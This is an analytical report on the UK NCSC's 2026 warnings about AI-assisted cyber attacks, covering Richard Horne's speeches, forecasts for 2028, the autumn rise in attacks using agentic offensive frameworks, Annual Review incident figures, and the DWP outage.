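According to the think tank RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026), Horne said in a lecture there on 17 June that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May 2026. He said the NCSC believed about 75% of them were linked to states. Professional Security's *RUSI Annual Security Lecture 2026, comment* (2026) gives the same period. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*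 (2026) instead places the incidents between January and May and attributes all of them to states.

Two hundred incidents is about 17 a month over a year, but 40 a month over five months. RUSI's version is safer to rely on because RUSI hosted the lecture. If it is right, most of the incidents happened before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the total can't show how the newest models affected the threat.

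The lecture also changed how Horne described the problem. He told boards to treat cyber security as a contest, rather than a risk they could reduce to a tolerable level and then leave alone. Infosecurity Magazine quoted him as saying that when executives ask when they will be done investing, "the answer is never". According to The Record, he also said that comparing a company's defences with those of its industry rivals was no use, because the only benchmark that mattered was the opponent. This is in tension with his recommendation of Cyber Essentials in April, because a firm can renew its certificate every year against much the same five controls while its attackers get much better.

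Horne also issued a public warning about AI with the heads of the cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance. *Cyber Security and AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, doesn't date the warning, so it is unclear where it falls among his speeches. Like the letter, the warning first recommends reducing exposure and patching faster. It also recommends replacing or dealing with old systems, tightening control over who can log in, and rehearsing for a breach on the assumption that one will happen. The five agency heads said that AI makes attacks more sophisticated, faster and more frequent, whereas Horne on his own had usually claimed only that it makes them faster and more frequent.

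The House of Commons Treasury Committee wrote to the NCSC about frontier AI models on 25 June, eleven weeks after the Mythos announcement (*Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026). The NCSC replied on 16 July (*Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair*, 2026). The committee published both letters on 2 September.

### What had hardened by November

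On 3 November Horne launched the NCSC's Annual Review, *The State of the Cyber Nation*. He opened his speech with the story of a woman running for a tube train, whose future depends on whether she gets through the doors. He said the country faced a similar choice, in which leaders could invest in better technology now or explain later why they had ignored the warnings (Horne, 2026, *Richard Horne's speech at the NCSC Annual Review 2026 launch*).

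Horne's central claim about old weaknesses had not changed since April, but his timing was much more definite. He had written "increasingly" in the letter, and now said the country faced a real prospect of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents "in the coming months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*.

Horne's forecast partly described something already under way. Three weeks after he spoke, the NCSC said a rise in AI-assisted attacks had begun in September, so the agency may well have had reports of them at the time. The forecast therefore deserves less credit for foresight than the April letter does.

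He also put more of the blame on underspending. "For decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap," he said, as quoted in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. In April he had offered Cyber Essentials as a way to give customers confidence, but in November he called it the starting point for security and wanted organisations to add protections according to their size and risk. The government was also spending more, including £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national system of automated defence, and £70 million on a centre to find vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

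Horne's comments about hostile states are harder to reconcile with what he told Sky News. He now said that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure and was the country best placed to do it, which sounds like a national security threat. But he had said "at present" in April, and in November he was concerned about what states would do with AI, so he may have seen no contradiction. The NCSC had also noticed Russian hackers adapting open-source models instead of building their own.

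The hope that AI would help defenders persisted after April, but with more conditions. In September Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, described it as an "inconvenient truth" that AI-enabled attacks would grow while automated defence might struggle to keep up. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he attributed this more to the risk of disruption than to the quality of the models. Attackers can let an AI agent try things on a company's network without caring what breaks, but a defender's agent that disconnects the wrong server may stop the company from trading, so managers want proof that an action is safe before they let a machine take it.

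The Annual Review took a similar view of who would benefit. According to techUK, the NCSC expected well-resourced organisations to gain most from defensive AI, while those with old technology and little money would fall behind and become more attractive targets. AI could therefore make a small firm less secure even if it improved security across the country as a whole.

### The forecasts for 2028

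The parts of the letter that reporters quoted contain none of the dated forecasts. Horne made the first at RUSI. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes him as saying it was "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known vulnerabilities in legacy technology in critical infrastructure. On the NCSC's scale, "highly likely" means a probability of 80% to 90%.

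In November the NCSC applied the same phrase to a more specific event, a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure involving AI-powered malware. The agency also expected Russia and China to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by 2028. The review's press release, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), is headlined "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The headline omits the 10% to 20% chance, implied by the NCSC's wording, that the forecast is wrong.

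The NCSC's May 2025 assessment was milder, giving a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable by 2027. The two assessments cover different events, so their probabilities can't be compared directly, but the agency had moved from describing exposure to predicting attacks.

The two newer forecasts also differ in how hard they would be to fulfil. The June forecast would arguably come true if one group of criminals used a chatbot to help exploit an old flaw at one water company. The November forecast requires ransomware, and much depends on what counts as "AI-powered". If the term includes malicious code written with a model's help, the forecast may come true without anyone being able to prove it, because finished code often doesn't show who or what wrote it. Malware that uses a model while it runs would be easier to recognise, since it has to contain the model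 or connect to one.

### The attacks since September

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that connect an AI model to ordinary hacking tools. The model plans a step, runs a tool, reads the result and decides what to try next, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). Some organisations had suffered outages, and in others the attackers had gained access to systems they could use for further attacks.

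Several of these frameworks, including ARTEX and Cairn, began as tools for lawful security testing. Anyone can download them for free, as UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* explains. Attackers combine them with cheap open models or buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers, according to the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026).

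Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security company Infrawatch counted 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 machines. This is evidence that the tools have spread widely, but not of how many attackers use them, because lawful testers use them too.

The NCSC judged that only the speed, persistence and low cost of the attacks were new, not the methods, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency also judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This assessment is close to what Horne had argued in April.

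The letter fits less well with the methods the frameworks used. The NCSC said they were finding leaked passwords, unchanged factory passwords, mistakes in server configuration files and badly protected APIs (the connections through which programs exchange data), and were mostly not exploiting software flaws, even known ones with patches available. Faster patching would therefore have done little to stop these attacks. The letter's advice to reduce exposure did apply directly to them, as did the rules on passwords and settings in Cyber Essentials.

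Free frameworks and cheap models explain the rise better than the availability of a model comparable to Mythos. AISI's estimates implied that attackers could download such a model at some point between August and November, when the rise began, but guessing passwords and looking for open APIs doesn't require one. The effects of more capable models may not have appeared yet.

The attacks also did not contradict the NCSC's forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. The agency described people working with models and frameworks, and the attacks were simple.

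The NCSC's eight-point advice for dealing with the frameworks starts with familiar steps, such as knowing which systems face the internet and closing those that outsiders don't need. Other steps target the way agents work. Because an agent learns from error messages, the NCSC advises organisations to make theirs uninformative. It also suggests leaving a fake password where no honest user would look. Any attempt to use the password raises an alarm, and it wastes the agent's time.

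Limiting login attempts can make speed less useful. An agent that can try 100 passwords a second on one account gets through a list of 10,000 common ones in under two minutes. If the system accepts only five attempts a minute on that account, the same list takes more than 33 hours, which gives someone a chance to notice. An attacker can get round this limit by trying a few passwords on each of thousands of accounts, which is one reason the NCSC also recommends strong authentication.

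These measures go beyond what Horne recommended in the letter. The NCSC still told organisations to put the basics first. It expected defensive AI to become the best answer in time, but said the programmes would take a while to mature.

### The Annual Review's incident figures

The review covers 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026, so it ends just as the rise begins. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) gives the figures for the year before.

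| | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of attacks | 1,727 | 1,831 | up 6% |
| Incidents needing NCSC support | 429 | 337 | down 21% |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 | down 61% |

In the first year of concern about Mythos, organisations reported slightly more attacks, but far fewer of them were serious. These numbers appear to contradict the letter, but only the last four and a half months of the year came after it, and the fall in the bottom row is hard to believe.

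Horne said in April that the rate was four a week and had been fairly steady since the previous October. At that rate, the total would have passed 130 by the day of his speech. The NCSC may have changed what it counts as nationally significant, or Horne may have been using the previous year's rate. Either way, the drop from 204 to 80 is poor evidence that Britain had become safer.

The Annual Review offers better support for Horne's account of methods. According to techUK, none of the AI use that the NCSC observed in real attacks had made a new class of attack possible, and most successful attacks relied on familiar weaknesses. Even state-linked intruders often used flaws that their victims could have patched. The agency expected attackers to use AI more to improve and scale up existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities, according to *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*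 (Boston 25 News, from the Associated Press).

Newly discovered flaws had still become a serious problem for defenders. In the last week of October, governments and companies rushed out security updates after researchers who were trying to help used AI to find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of the world's websites depend on. Either flaw might have let an attacker control a web server without a password. Horne had forecast this pressure to patch quickly.

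The figures can't show how many attacks used AI. The NCSC sorts incidents by seriousness, and victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. Even 3,000 login attempts in a minute wouldn't prove it, because ordinary programs could do that long before AI. An AI agent is easier to recognise when it changes its attempts in response to what it has just learned, but only an organisation that keeps detailed records will see that pattern.

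"A marked rise" has the same weakness, because reports of the NCSC's statement give no figures for September or the months before. Some of the rise could also reflect greater awareness. After a summer of warnings, a technician who would once have written "automated scan" in an incident report might now write "AI agent". Greater awareness is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because many sectors reported incidents and the attackers were using named frameworks.

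### Two attacks on everyday services

On 26 November, two days after the NCSC's statement, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) detected an attempt to break into its systems. It took the websites for universal credit, state pensions and disability benefits offline as a precaution. Universal credit came back online early the following week. A week after the attack, the department had also restored the main platforms for state pensions and child maintenance, according to LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*.

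The DWP said regular payments continued as normal and it had no evidence that customers' data had been lost, though the investigation was still open. It brought in an extra 600 staff to answer phones.

Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told MPs on 30 November that the cyber attack on the DWP was "AI-enabled". He based this on the "speed and nature" of the activity and on the investigation so far, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. The government has not published the methods or named the attackers, and IBTimes UK warns against treating its assessment as a completed forensic finding. Speed alone would be weak evidence. The nature of the activity could be much stronger evidence if investigators saw the attempts adapt as they went, but Burnham didn't describe it.

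The DWP's response fits Horne's advice to notice attacks early and act fast. Burnham said officials had followed a "well-rehearsed plan". In ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*, Trevor Dearing, of the security company Illumio, praised the department for acting quickly but called such shutdowns a "symptom of limited containment". He said an organisation with a huge network full of old systems has to switch everything off if it can't tell how far an intruder has got. If he is right about the DWP, better separation between its systems would have kept more of its websites running. How the attackers tried to get in is still unknown, so it is unclear whether patches or stronger passwords would have stopped them.

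The other well-known case has no established link to AI. In October, hackers changed the refrigeration controls at French supermarkets. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* reports that some units rose above 50°C and the shops had to throw food away. Suspected attacks followed in several other European countries in November. Hackers also warmed British meat suppliers' refrigerators by attacking the same kind of software.

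Horne used the French attacks in his November speech to show how easily someone could disrupt civilian life through connected equipment. The attacks support his complaint about technology that organisations buy cheaply and then neglect. They do not support his forecast about AI, because hackers could have changed the settings of a poorly protected refrigerator years ago.

### Did organisations that followed the advice do better?

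The NCSC's judgement that good practice would have stopped nearly all the autumn attacks rests on how those attacks worked. That is a sound basis for the simplest ones, because an agent that gets in by trying a factory password would fail if the password had been changed. But the judgement covers only the attacks that the NCSC saw. The agency is less likely to have seen attacks by skilled intruders who leave few traces, and good practice may work less well against them.

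To measure the benefit, someone would have to compare organisations that followed the advice with those that didn't. Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 firms follow it, and 100 of the 100,000 suffer a break-in. If 20 of the 100 victims had followed the advice, it made no difference, because 20% of all firms followed it. If only five had, the firms that followed it were nearly 80% less likely to suffer a break-in than those that didn't. The incident totals that ITPro and techUK report from the Annual Review don't separate victims that followed the advice from those that didn't.

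The finding that many intruders used unpatched flaws does not by itself show that faster patching protects organisations. The median time to finish installing a patch is 43 days, so most organisations are slow, and most victims would be slow even if speed made no difference. The advice may also have successes that nobody records. When an agent fails to get past a well-protected login page and moves on to another company, the first company has no incident to report to the NCSC and may never know that it was a target.
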